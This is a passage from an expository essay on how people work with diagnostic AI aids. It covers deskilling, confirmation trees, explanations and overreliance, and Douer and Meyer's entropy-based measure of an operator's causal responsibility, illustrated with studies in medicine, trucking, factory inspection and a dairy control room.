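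A loss of skill would explain this drop. A doctor who expects the program to point out growths may search less actively, and the habit could persist when the program is off. But the study was observational, and other things changed over the same period. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the introduction to about 1,380 after it, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients after the introduction, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it. Since the aid usually raises detection, this suggests that either something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find, or the loss of skill outweighed the program's help. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would help to distinguish between these explanations.

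In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an experiment with beginners. They taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge whether growths on lung scans were cancerous. After a lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of the trainees, an AI outlined the growth in each case, gave a probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the growth's volume and density. All the trainees then judged 30 new scans, again with or without the AI.

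| AI during training | AI during the test | Share of scans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.678 |
| Yes | No | 0.710 |
| No | Yes | 0.755 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.813 |

Training with the AI raised accuracy in later work without it from 0.678 to 0.710, or about one more correct scan in 30. The confidence interval for this gain is 0.002 to 0.063, so the true gain could be close to zero. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (0.833), and even the best group would have done slightly better by always following it.

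A second experiment with 240 other trainees produced larger gains. One group used the AI for the first 15 scans of the test and then worked without it. On the last 15 scans, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI, so using it had taught them something they could apply without it.

He and colleagues think this worked because the scan stayed in view next to the AI's answer, so the trainees could learn which features go with cancer. They contrast this with studies in which people copied complete solutions from a language model and later did worse without it. Prizes for the best performers may also have encouraged the trainees to think about each case.

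Training with an AI may reduce the benefit of having several people judge the same case. He et al. calculated how accurate a majority vote among three trainees would be. For those who had trained with the AI and worked without it, the vote would be right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been independent. This shortfall was slightly larger than among trainees who had never used the AI.

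These findings are compatible with the Polish study. The trainees had little skill to lose, and the experiments were too short to show what years of reliance would do. An aid could speed up a beginner's learning and still let an expert's skills fade. Whether that loss matters depends on how often the expert has to work without the aid and whether the hospital checks how well they do so.

### Collision warnings in trucks

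Outcomes are easier to count on the road than in medicine, because a crash happens within seconds and leaves a police record. In *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (2021), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, used such records to compare heavy trucks from 62 companies. Some trucks had only a forward collision warning, and others also had automatic emergency braking.

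Per mile, trucks with only the warning ran into the back of other vehicles 44% less often than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic braking did so 41% less often. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the reductions were 22% and 12%, respectively. A purely diagnostic aid was therefore associated with a large reduction in crashes among professional drivers, although the study did not measure how accurate the warnings were or how often drivers obeyed them.

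The companies did not assign the systems at random. Newer trucks are more likely to have them and may be safer in other ways, so the systems may not have caused all of the reduction. The comparison between the two systems is also incomplete, because automatic braking may make a severe crash milder, and a count of crashes does not measure severity.

Automatic braking made a clearer difference in ordinary cars. In a 2017 study at the same institute, Jessica Cicchino found that a warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking by 50%. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than other motorists, so automatic braking may add less for them, but neither study tested this.

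## When should the human make the final decision?

Automatic emergency braking takes over because a driver may have no time to act. Most diagnostic work allows more time, so an organisation can choose, within legal limits, who makes the final decision and what each party sees beforehand. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
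| Aid first, person decides | The case and the aid's answer together | Similar accuracy, different evidence, little time per case |
| Person first, then the aid | The aid's answer, after a provisional judgement | The same, but with more time, and people who accept advice too readily |
| Independent judgements and a rule | The case only | Similar accuracy, different errors, mistakes costly enough to pay for extra opinions |
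| Aid settles the clear cases | Only the unclear cases | An aid that is rarely wrong when confident, people who do well where it is unsure, scarce human time |
| Aid alone | Nothing | An aid far more accurate than people, or people with little evidence of their own |

### Does it help to judge first?

A person who gives a provisional answer before seeing the aid's advice has to examine the case, and can then compare the advice with that answer. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, tested this with physicians who thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Some received AI advice along with the clinical information, some received it after an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Those who received the advice after an initial diagnosis performed best.

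*Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, found a drawback to giving a provisional answer before seeing the aid's. Radiologists who did this agreed with the aid less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

Confidence in the first answer seems to be part of the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, so someone who would switch half the time at one level of confidence would switch 37% of the time when one point more confident. The analysis took account of whether each answer was correct, so confident people being right more often doesn't fully explain the result. But the analysis was exploratory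 and had only 27 participants.

Making an initial judgment before seeing the aid's advice therefore suits people who accept advice too easily. It may worsen the decisions of people who already give a good aid too little weight, as most participants in the laboratory experiments did.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. One person and the aid judge the case separately. If their answers match, that answer is the decision. If they differ, a second person makes the final decision, also without seeing the aid's answer.

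If pH is the probability that a person is right, pA is the probability that the aid is right, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

The first term covers cases that the first person and the aid both get right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly.

Suppose inspectors are right 80% of the time and a classifier 85%. The tree is then right 91% of the time and needs a second inspector for 29% of discs, an average of 1.3 inspectors per disc. A majority vote among three inspectors would be right 90% of the time but would take an average of 2.3 inspectors per disc, even if the third voted only to break ties. A single inspector who used the classifier's verdict perfectly would be right about 89% of the time.

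Meyer and Kuchar cite a proof that, if everyone uses the information optimally, letting one judge decide after seeing another's answer is never worse than combining their separate answers by a rule. The tree can do better only because it sometimes adds a person or because people use advice badly.

Berger and colleagues re-analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. None of these people had made decisions using a tree, so the researchers simulated it. For each case, they combined the aid's answer with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people. They compared the results with those of people who had seen the aid's advice.

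| Task | Gain over advice (percentage points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (24 cases) | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (196 cases) | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
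| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better on all ten, though in four the interval includes zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but the plain average of the ten gains is only 3.4. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rearrest data supply over 60% of the cases. The comparison also favours the tree because it used 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, against one person with advice. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost but did not compare the tree with two people who both had advice.

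The gain comes from cases where the person and the aid disagree. If people never change an answer that matches the aid's, the paper's averages imply roughly these results for 100 cases.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after advice | Right with the tree | Right with the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the aid | 21 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| Only the person | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
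| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer. They switched 34% of the time when the aid was right and they were wrong, and 20% of the time when the aid was wrong and they were right. With correct advice as the signal, those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. The second person in the tree had to judge only the case, not the advice, and sided with the aid in 71% of the disagreements where the aid was right.

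On these averages, however, the tree does no better than the aid alone. The tree overrules the aid only when two people independently disagree with it. This happened in about 12 of 100 cases, and the two people were right in only about half of them. How often they were right varied between datasets.

A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), is even less favourable on this point. On six datasets, the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, with 28–44% fewer human judgements, but the aid alone beat the tree on all six. People tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and to some extent as the aid, so a second person who disagrees with the aid adds much less evidence than if errors were independent. With independent errors, an inspector who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, two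 who agree have odds of 16 to 1, and only an aid that is right more than 94% of the time should beat them.

### Where the tree's gain shrinks or vanishes

The tree's advantage over advice depends heavily on the second person. The advantage averaged 8 points when the first person was in the weakest third of performers and 1.9 points when the first person was in the strongest third. But when the second person was in the weakest third, people did 1 to 3 points better with advice than with the tree. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best performers for tiebreaks.

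The advantage can reverse when hardly anyone can do the task. People judging hotel reviews without help were right only 51% of the time, while the aid was right 87% of the time. In one version of that experiment, people saw the aid's answer and its accuracy and outperformed the tree by 6 points, but they would have done better still by following the aid every time.

When the aid was wrong, the tree was also about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. This matters most if the aid's errors are unusually serious.

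An organisation can adjust the tree for how harmful misses and false alarms are by changing the aid's cutoff. If the aid flags every disc as cracked, a disc is rejected when either inspector calls it cracked. If the aid flags none, both inspectors have to call the disc cracked. Cutoffs in between give intermediate mixes of misses and false alarms.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations can change how often people agree with an aid without making them better at spotting its errors, even though developers often add explanations for that purpose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Varying the explanations and level of detail changed how often they followed its advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When they overrode the aid, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Amin and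 colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations may increase overreliance.

People using a diagnostic aid can become more accurate without getting better at catching its mistakes. Suppose they choose between two answers and accept a 75% reliable aid's answer in 70% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. They will be right 60% of the time. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 80%, equally for right and wrong answers, they will be right 65% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes compliance with an accurate system from appropriate reliance, which requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

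Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with explained advice in 16 experimental conditions. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. But in three of the 11, people had seen only an explanation without the aid's answer, so those are weak tests of explained advice. Dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

Explanations may work better if they point to what the person doesn't know. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that only the AI could use them. The AI's estimate alone reduced people's error by 6.0 percentage points. With a standard explanation, which listed how much each fact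 raised or lowered the estimate, the reduction was no larger, at 5.9 points. It rose to 6.9 points when the explanation also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. The researchers created this knowledge gap themselves, so the benefit might be smaller where the gap is harder to identify.

Another option is to have the AI generate questions meant to make people reflect on its suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), such questions helped people follow more of the correct suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones, though they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

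### Leaving the clear cases to the aid

An aid that reliably estimates its own confidence can decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. Suppose an inspector and a classifier each have a d′ of 2, half the discs are cracked, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Working alone, each is right 84% of the time. If the classifier decides only when its confidence is at least 80%, it decides two-thirds of the discs and gets 93% of those right. The inspector judges the others without seeing the classifier's answer.

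If the inspector is as accurate on these discs as on any others, 90% of all decisions will be right. That is about as good as an inspector could do by examining every disc and making ideal use of a red or green light, and it takes a third of the time. But discs that are unclear to the classifier may be hard for people too. If the inspector gets only 70% of them right, overall accuracy falls to 85%, hardly better than the classifier alone. Nobody examines the 4.5% of discs that the classifier gets wrong while at least 80% sure, so this arrangement is dangerous if confident mistakes are very costly. (MASAI's routing was more cautious, since a radiologist still read every examination.)

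In an earlier version of their chest X-ray study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) looked for the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. They found it best to assign cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using its predictions.

### When does the aid do better alone?

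In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who makes ideal use of an aid always adds something, so removing them never improves accuracy. But a person who counts shared clues twice can make the result less accurate than a strong aid would be alone. For the earlier inspector, who estimates the depth of a crack from 20 clues, the table shows how many clues a program needs before it does better alone than the inspector does with its help.

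| Share of the program's clues that the inspector already has | Clues the program needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 115 |
| 25% | 51 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 21 |

At an overlap of 70%, the pair is the best choice only between 16 and 21 clues. Above 75%, the pair is never best, so the inspector should work alone until the program has 20 clues, and the program should work alone after that.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be unavoidable if aids keep improving and people's use of them does not. Their conclusion also requires that the program can get enough clues. If it could never get more than 40 and the overlap were 25%, the inspector with the program would still do better than the program alone.

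The assumption that people don't improve is too strong in general. In He and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate trainees were those who had both trained with the AI and worked with it. They may have learned something about using it, although better scan reading could also explain the result. In the drone task, many students changed how they used the alarm within a single session.

But it is easier to learn how often an aid is right than to learn which clues it shares with you, and the mistake in the model is about shared clues. People also need feedback to learn, and a new version of the aid can make what they have learned obsolete. Amin and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues which showed that an update can make an AI more accurate while making the people who use it perform worse. Whether people keep up therefore depends partly on how often the aid changes.

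Even ideal use may not justify the cost of a person's time. An operator with a d′ of 1 who makes perfect use of an aid with a d′ of 2 prevents only about seven of the aid's mistakes per 1,000 cases, or one for every 143 judgements. If each takes a minute, a mistake has to cost more than about two hours and 20 minutes of the operator's time to make the work worthwhile. In general, on accuracy alone, a person should stay in routine decisions when

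gain in accuracy × cost of a mistake > cost of the person's time per case

### Keeping a person who rarely changes the result

Average accuracy may not show what a person contributes when something unusual happens. Suppose a new supplier's discs crack in a way the brake-disc classifier often misses, and its hit rate falls from 90% to 50%. On a line that makes 10,000 discs a day, 1% of them cracked, the number of red lights falls only from 585 to 545, but the number of cracked discs that get a green light rises from 10 to 50 without any warning from the classifier.

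Someone who can recognise the new cracks would notice the problem, but they don't have to make every decision. An inspector who thoroughly examined 500 discs with green lights each day would find about three cracked ones in a five-day week before the change and about 13 after it. The factory could automate routine decisions and still detect the problem within days, provided it acted on what the inspector found.

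A person can also hear an objection. An applicant refused a loan may know a fact that the program never received, and staff with the authority to change the decision can take it into account. A bank could let the program make the initial decisions and have staff hear appeals. Appeals work less well for a missed tumour, because the patient doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

Managers can decide how serious misses and false alarms are and set the cutoff accordingly, without reviewing individual cases. But one patient may dread an unnecessary biopsy while another wants every doubt resolved. A doctor who talks to both can treat the same 5% risk differently, which a single cutoff doesn't allow.

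None of this justifies keeping someone who merely approves the aid's output. An inspector who has only seven seconds per disc, can't see the disc, or has a manager who penalises every disagreement with the aid can't detect a new kind of crack or consider an objection fairly. The organisation then pays for a person's time but gets no more accuracy than the aid alone would provide, and the public may believe there is a safeguard when there isn't.

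The rate of agreement doesn't show whether a person is really checking the aid's answers, since a careful person should almost always agree with an excellent aid. A better test is to slip in some cases where the aid is known to be wrong and the evidence shows it, then count how many the person catches. In the confirmation tree, people answer before they see the aid's output, which makes it harder to copy, but they could still answer carelessly and leave it to the second person to correct them. If people fail the test, the organisation can give them more time and better evidence, or move them to sampling and appeals, where they may do more good.

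## How much of the outcome does the operator cause?

An inspector can have the final say on every disc and still have little effect on which discs leave the factory. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure the influence of a person in that position. It covers only causal responsibility, meaning the difference the operator makes to the outcome.

The model uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is zero when the result is certain and highest when all results are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An inspector who rejects 90% of discs is easier to predict than a coin, and their next decision has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If p is the probability of each possible result, then

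H(X) = −sum over all results of [p × log₂ p]

Call the operator's decision X and the aid's output Y. Imagine a colleague in another room who has to guess whether the inspector will reject the next disc. Telling the colleague the colour of the light usually removes some of the uncertainty. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share of causal responsibility as the fraction that remains:

operator's share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

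H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision once the colleague knows the colour. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the decision and the colour together minus the uncertainty about the colour alone. The share is 0 if the colour determines the decision and 1 if knowing the colour does not help predict the decision.

The earlier inspector and aid, each with a d′ of 1, made these decisions on 1,000 discs.

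| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 548 | 57 | 605 |
| Green light | 121 | 274 | 395 |
| Total | 669 | 331 | 1,000 |

A colleague who doesn't know the light's colour has 0.916 bits of uncertainty about whether the inspector will reject a disc. If the light is red, this falls to 0.450 bits, because the inspector rejects nine in ten of those discs. If it is green, the uncertainty is 0.889 bits. The average, weighted by how often each colour appears, is 0.623 bits, so the inspector's share is 0.623 / 0.916, or 0.68.

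(In their report on the factory experiment, Douer and Meyer print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which would give 0.74 here. This is a misprint, since the predictions in the same paper fit the correct formula.)

### What the model predicts

If the operator uses the aid ideally and the same error weights apply to both, the operator's share of the outcome rises with their own sensitivity (d′) and falls as the aid's improves. Douer and Meyer calculated shares for a weapon system that classifies possible targets and leaves the decision to engage to a person. The operator's share fell below 20% when the aid's d′ was more than double the operator's. It was close to zero when the aid's d′ was three times the operator's, and close to 100% when the aid's d′ was a third of the operator's.

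When the operator and the aid were equally sensitive, the operator's share of the outcome was 60–80% if both were poor and 40–60% if both were good. The share was higher when both were poor because a poor aid gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

An operator with a 20% share may overrule the aid in far fewer than one case in five. Suppose the operator has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 2, signals and noise are equally common, and both errors are equally serious. The operator's share is then 20%, but an ideal operator overrules the aid in only about 32 of 1,000 cases, rightly in about 19 and wrongly in about 13. Entropy gives a lot of weight to rare events, so these few departures from the aid add up to a sizeable share.

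The operator's share of the outcome also grows when the operator and the designer weigh errors differently. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10% when their cutoffs (β) were similar and 40–50% when the cutoffs differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares much more about false alarms than the designer did has good reason to discount the aid's alarms, however well the aid separates signal from noise.

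Weapons policies often distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from one "on the loop", who can stop an attack that will otherwise proceed. In Douer and Meyer's model, both cause the same share of the outcome because they see the same evidence and can reach the same decisions. But the model leaves out time. If the operator is distracted for ten seconds, an attack that needs approval is delayed, while one that proceeds by default goes ahead.

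### The factory experiment

The factory experiment tested whether people's shares match these predictions. Douer and Meyer gave half of the 60 students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). They calculated the measured share by putting the students' actual decisions into the formula, leaving out the early trials in which the students were still learning.

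| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best d′ of the pair | Actual d′ of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted students' share of causal responsibility well with the weak aid and less well with the strong one. Its largest error was for weaker students with the strong aid, whose share was nearly four times the prediction. Their extra responsibility came largely from extra mistakes. They reached an effective sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to follow the aid every time.

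Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability, but the students apparently knew that the aid was better. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the strong aid's ability at 5.4 on average, and the weaker students rated their own at 4.5. They moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but the gap between the two was 2.0 when the best gap was 3.9. This looks like the sluggishness found in the dot task, although the ratings can't show whether the students knew how much better the aid was.

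In a second experiment, 30 other students with a d′ of 1 used two aids, each with a d′ of 2.3. One had the same cutoff as before. The other was far more lenient, with a β of 0.03, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also showed red for 65% of intact ones. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12% with the first aid and 73% with the second. The measured shares were 43% and 85%.

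The lenient aid's red lights were right only 51% of the time, so students had to rely on their own judgement for most items. Its green lights were right 99% of the time, and an ideal student would have accepted practically every item that got one. The students still rejected some of these items. Their average cutoff after a green light was 0.6, which means rejecting about 14% of intact items, while the best cutoff was 4.6. With this aid, their effective sensitivity was 1.0, no better than they could have managed without it.

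Students rated the lenient aid's ability at 3.6 and the other aid's at 5.9, although the two were equally sensitive. The lower rating is understandable because a badly placed cutoff makes an aid less informative. A factory could therefore raise its inspectors' share of responsibility by installing a less useful aid.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This shows that the measured share rises in step with the predicted one, but a correlation can be almost perfect even if the prediction is 12% and the result is 46%. The model is good at ranking arrangements by how much operators will contribute, but predicting the amount requires a correction for disuse.

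### How much do operators think they contribute?

After using each aid, the students rated how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer turned these answers into a rating of the student's own contribution. Douer and Meyer (2020) then added observers in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. In each of 30 pairs of engineering students, one person (the actor) did the factory task with a d′ of 1 while the other watched from behind. Both then rated the actor's contribution.

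| Who rated whose contribution | With the weak aid | With the strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: weaker students, their own | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| First experiment: stronger students, their own | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Pairs: actors, their own | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Pairs: observers, the actor's | 4.2 | 3.1 |

All four groups correctly gave the person less credit when the aid was strong. The actors' measured shares were 81% with the weak aid and 49% with the strong one, close to the shares of the weaker students who worked without an audience.

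People seem to have based these ratings mainly on how good the aid appeared. In both of the earlier experiments, the perceived quality of the aid accounted for more of the link between predicted share and self-rating than the measured share did. The students gave both ratings at the same time, so the analysis can't establish that one opinion caused the other. But if perceived quality did influence the self-ratings, that would explain why someone who constantly overrules an excellent aid might still feel they contributed little.

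Observers distinguished less between the two aids than actors did. At the end, actors reported relying much more on the strong aid than on the weak one (6.2 on a seven-point scale), but observers thought the actors had relied on it only a little more (5.0). Actors also rated the weak aid's ability below their own, although both had a d′ of 1. Observers who saw the weak aid first rated it somewhat above the actor. Actors thus tended to attribute errors to the aid, while these observers tended to attribute them to the actor.

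Douer and Meyer connect this with the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or ability and neglect their circumstances. They warn that managers may blame operators who were right to trust an aid. The experiment gives limited support for this because, averaged over both aids, observers rated the actors' contribution about as highly as the actors did. The stakes were also low. An actor who accepted a defective item lost only two points and had a slightly smaller chance of winning a modest cash prize.

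It is less clear whether people judge others' responsibility differently from their own. In the first experiment, students also rated their agreement that a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". They rated this higher than their own contribution, giving it 5.9 for the weak aid and 4.3 (weaker students) or 5.0 (stronger students) for the strong one. After rescaling both ratings, Douer and Meyer concluded that people judged themselves and others similarly. But rescaling can hide a difference in the overall level. Because of the wording, students might also have agreed that an inspector "remains responsible" simply because inspecting is the inspector's job.

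### A dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 tanks, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, an electrical fault in a sensor triggers an alert for a tank that still contains milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and within about five minutes the production line starts to release a green product.

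Each tank empties about 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators can try to remember when they last filled a tank, and they estimated they would be right 90% of the time. They can also walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels. Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average.

If an alert sounds but the operator remembers the tank as full, the probability that it contains milk is still only 0.22% by Bayes' rule. The expected cost of flushing it is about 11 shekels, while that of checking it is about 748. The operator should always press the button, so X is completely predictable from Y and the operator's share is zero.

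This calculation treats all memories as equally reliable. Checking becomes worthwhile once the chance that the tank contains milk exceeds 13%, and an operator who had personally filled it ten minutes earlier might well put the chance above that. The operator's share would then be slightly above zero.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five factory staff and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss in each. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning, which cost 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The factory's own control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The factory's own supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers.

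The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called him. The model didn't include calling as an action, and a call would have been much cheaper than climbing a tank. But the factory gets about 144 of these alerts a day, or one every ten minutes. Even if every call revealed the truth, calling would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert on average. Calling makes sense if the operator has a particular reason for doubt, but the story includes no such reason.

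In the second incident the tank was partly full, the alert seemed plausible and the loss was 2,000 shekels. This time the supervisor and the two managers considered the operator only partly responsible. In the third, an operator who suspected a false alert went to check and found the tank empty. The check cost 750 shekels in lost time. Most of the staff approved of it, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay. Staff at this factory could therefore blame an operator for trusting an alert or for checking one.

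Douer and colleagues rightly call these answers anecdotal, because they come from only one person in each job. The staff may also have been thinking about who must answer for the outcome, rather than how much the operator caused it. Someone can believe that the operator must answer for a ruined tank, because the control room is the operator's job, and still accept that any sensible person would have pressed the button.

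Other research finds that observers can hold people responsible for more than they could control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. A nominal supervisor could therefore be blamed despite having little influence.

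But the presence of a machine doesn't always change how people see responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people divide money jointly with either another person or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies in which 628 participants read about humans and machines acting autonomously in driving, medicine and the military. Blame depended on who had broken a norm, human or machine, and in one study, participants who blamed one party more tended to blame the other less. If this holds for aided decisions, the dairy managers' harshness may come less from a view about automation than from a belief that a good operator double-checks.

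### What does the share measure?

The operator in the dairy does the right thing every time and gets a zero. Applying the formula to other kinds of operator shows more clearly which behavior gets a high score. The table again assumes an operator with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2, with signals and noise equally common and both errors equally serious.

| What the operator does | Operator's share | Correct decisions |
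|---|---|---|
| Combines the light with their own evidence ideally | 20% | 85% |
| Always follows the light | 0% | 84% |
| Always does the opposite of the light | 0% | 16% |
| Ignores the light and uses their own evidence | 95% | 69% |
| Flips a coin | 100% | 50% |

An operator who decides by flipping a coin gets the maximum score, because the aid's light doesn't help predict how the coin will land. An operator who always contradicts the light scores zero, even though doing so causes a disaster, because their decisions are perfectly predictable from the light.

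The operator who ignores the light makes every decision alone, yet their share is 95%. The missing 5% arises because both the operator and the aid tend to be right, so the colour of the light helps to predict the decision even if the operator never looks at it. The better they both are, the larger this effect. If the operator also had a d′ of 2 and still ignored the light, the share would be 84%. If both were perfect, it would be 0%. Swapping X and Y in the formula would give the perfect aid a share of 0% as well, so the formula would assign neither of them any responsibility for the correct decisions.

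The share therefore measures how unpredictable the operator's decisions are to someone who knows only the aid's output. It doesn't measure how good those decisions are, because the formula contains no information about which ones were right. It also doesn't measure control, because an operator whose decisions are predictable can still decide otherwise. The dairy operator, for example, could leave the button alone at any time.

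Under Douer and Meyer's assumptions, unpredictability has a more useful meaning. An ideal operator departs from the aid only because of their own evidence, so the predicted share reflects how much that evidence matters to the decision. A low figure warns a designer that the person will have little to add, whatever their job title. That is the main use Douer and Meyer propose for the model, and it survives the odd cases, since ideal operators don't flip coins. (The case of two perfect detectors remains a problem, because there the operator's evidence is excellent but redundant.)

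A measured share is harder to interpret. If it is higher than predicted, as with the weaker students, the excess could come from distrust, carelessness or knowledge not included in the model. Comparing the pair's accuracy with the aid's accuracy alone helps to distinguish these explanations. In the table, the ideal operator prevents about seven mistakes per 1,000 cases and the coin-flipper adds about 341. This change in the number of mistakes is closer to what most people mean by causing an outcome.

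### Counting the changes that would make a decision matter

The *pivotality* measure asks whether the result would have been different if one person had acted differently. If it would, that person's action was pivotal. If not, the measure counts the smallest number of other changes, N, needed to make it pivotal. The person's responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

Suppose three inspectors decide by majority vote whether to accept a disc, and all three vote to accept it. Changing one inspector's vote would change the outcome only if another inspector had also voted to reject, so N is 1 and each inspector's responsibility is 1/2. In a two-to-one vote, N is 0 and each inspector in the majority has a responsibility of 1.

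This measure handles redundant contributions better than the entropy share does. Suppose a factory rejects any disc that either the inspector or the classifier flags. If both flag a disc, neither flag was pivotal, but each would have been pivotal without the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Two perfect detectors would therefore split responsibility equally for every defect.

But pivotality is not very useful when the operator has the final say. An inspector who presses "Accept" could always have pressed "Reject", so N is 0 and the inspector's responsibility is 1, however good the light is and however little the inspector can see. The dairy operator also scores 1, although the same decision scores 0 under the entropy share. Pivotality measures the operator's power to change the result, while the entropy share measures how much of their own information they use. People often confuse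 the two when they argue about a "human in the loop".

Douer and Meyer object that pivotality is deterministic and applies to a known set of actions after the event, so a designer can't use it to predict the operator's average contribution. It also counts every hypothetical change equally, whether one tired inspector votes differently or an almost infallible classifier makes a mistake.

### Responsibility for a single decision

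After an accident, investigators examine one particular decision. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its internal risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Bank staff receive many false warnings, so ignoring one that proves correct was not necessarily foolish.

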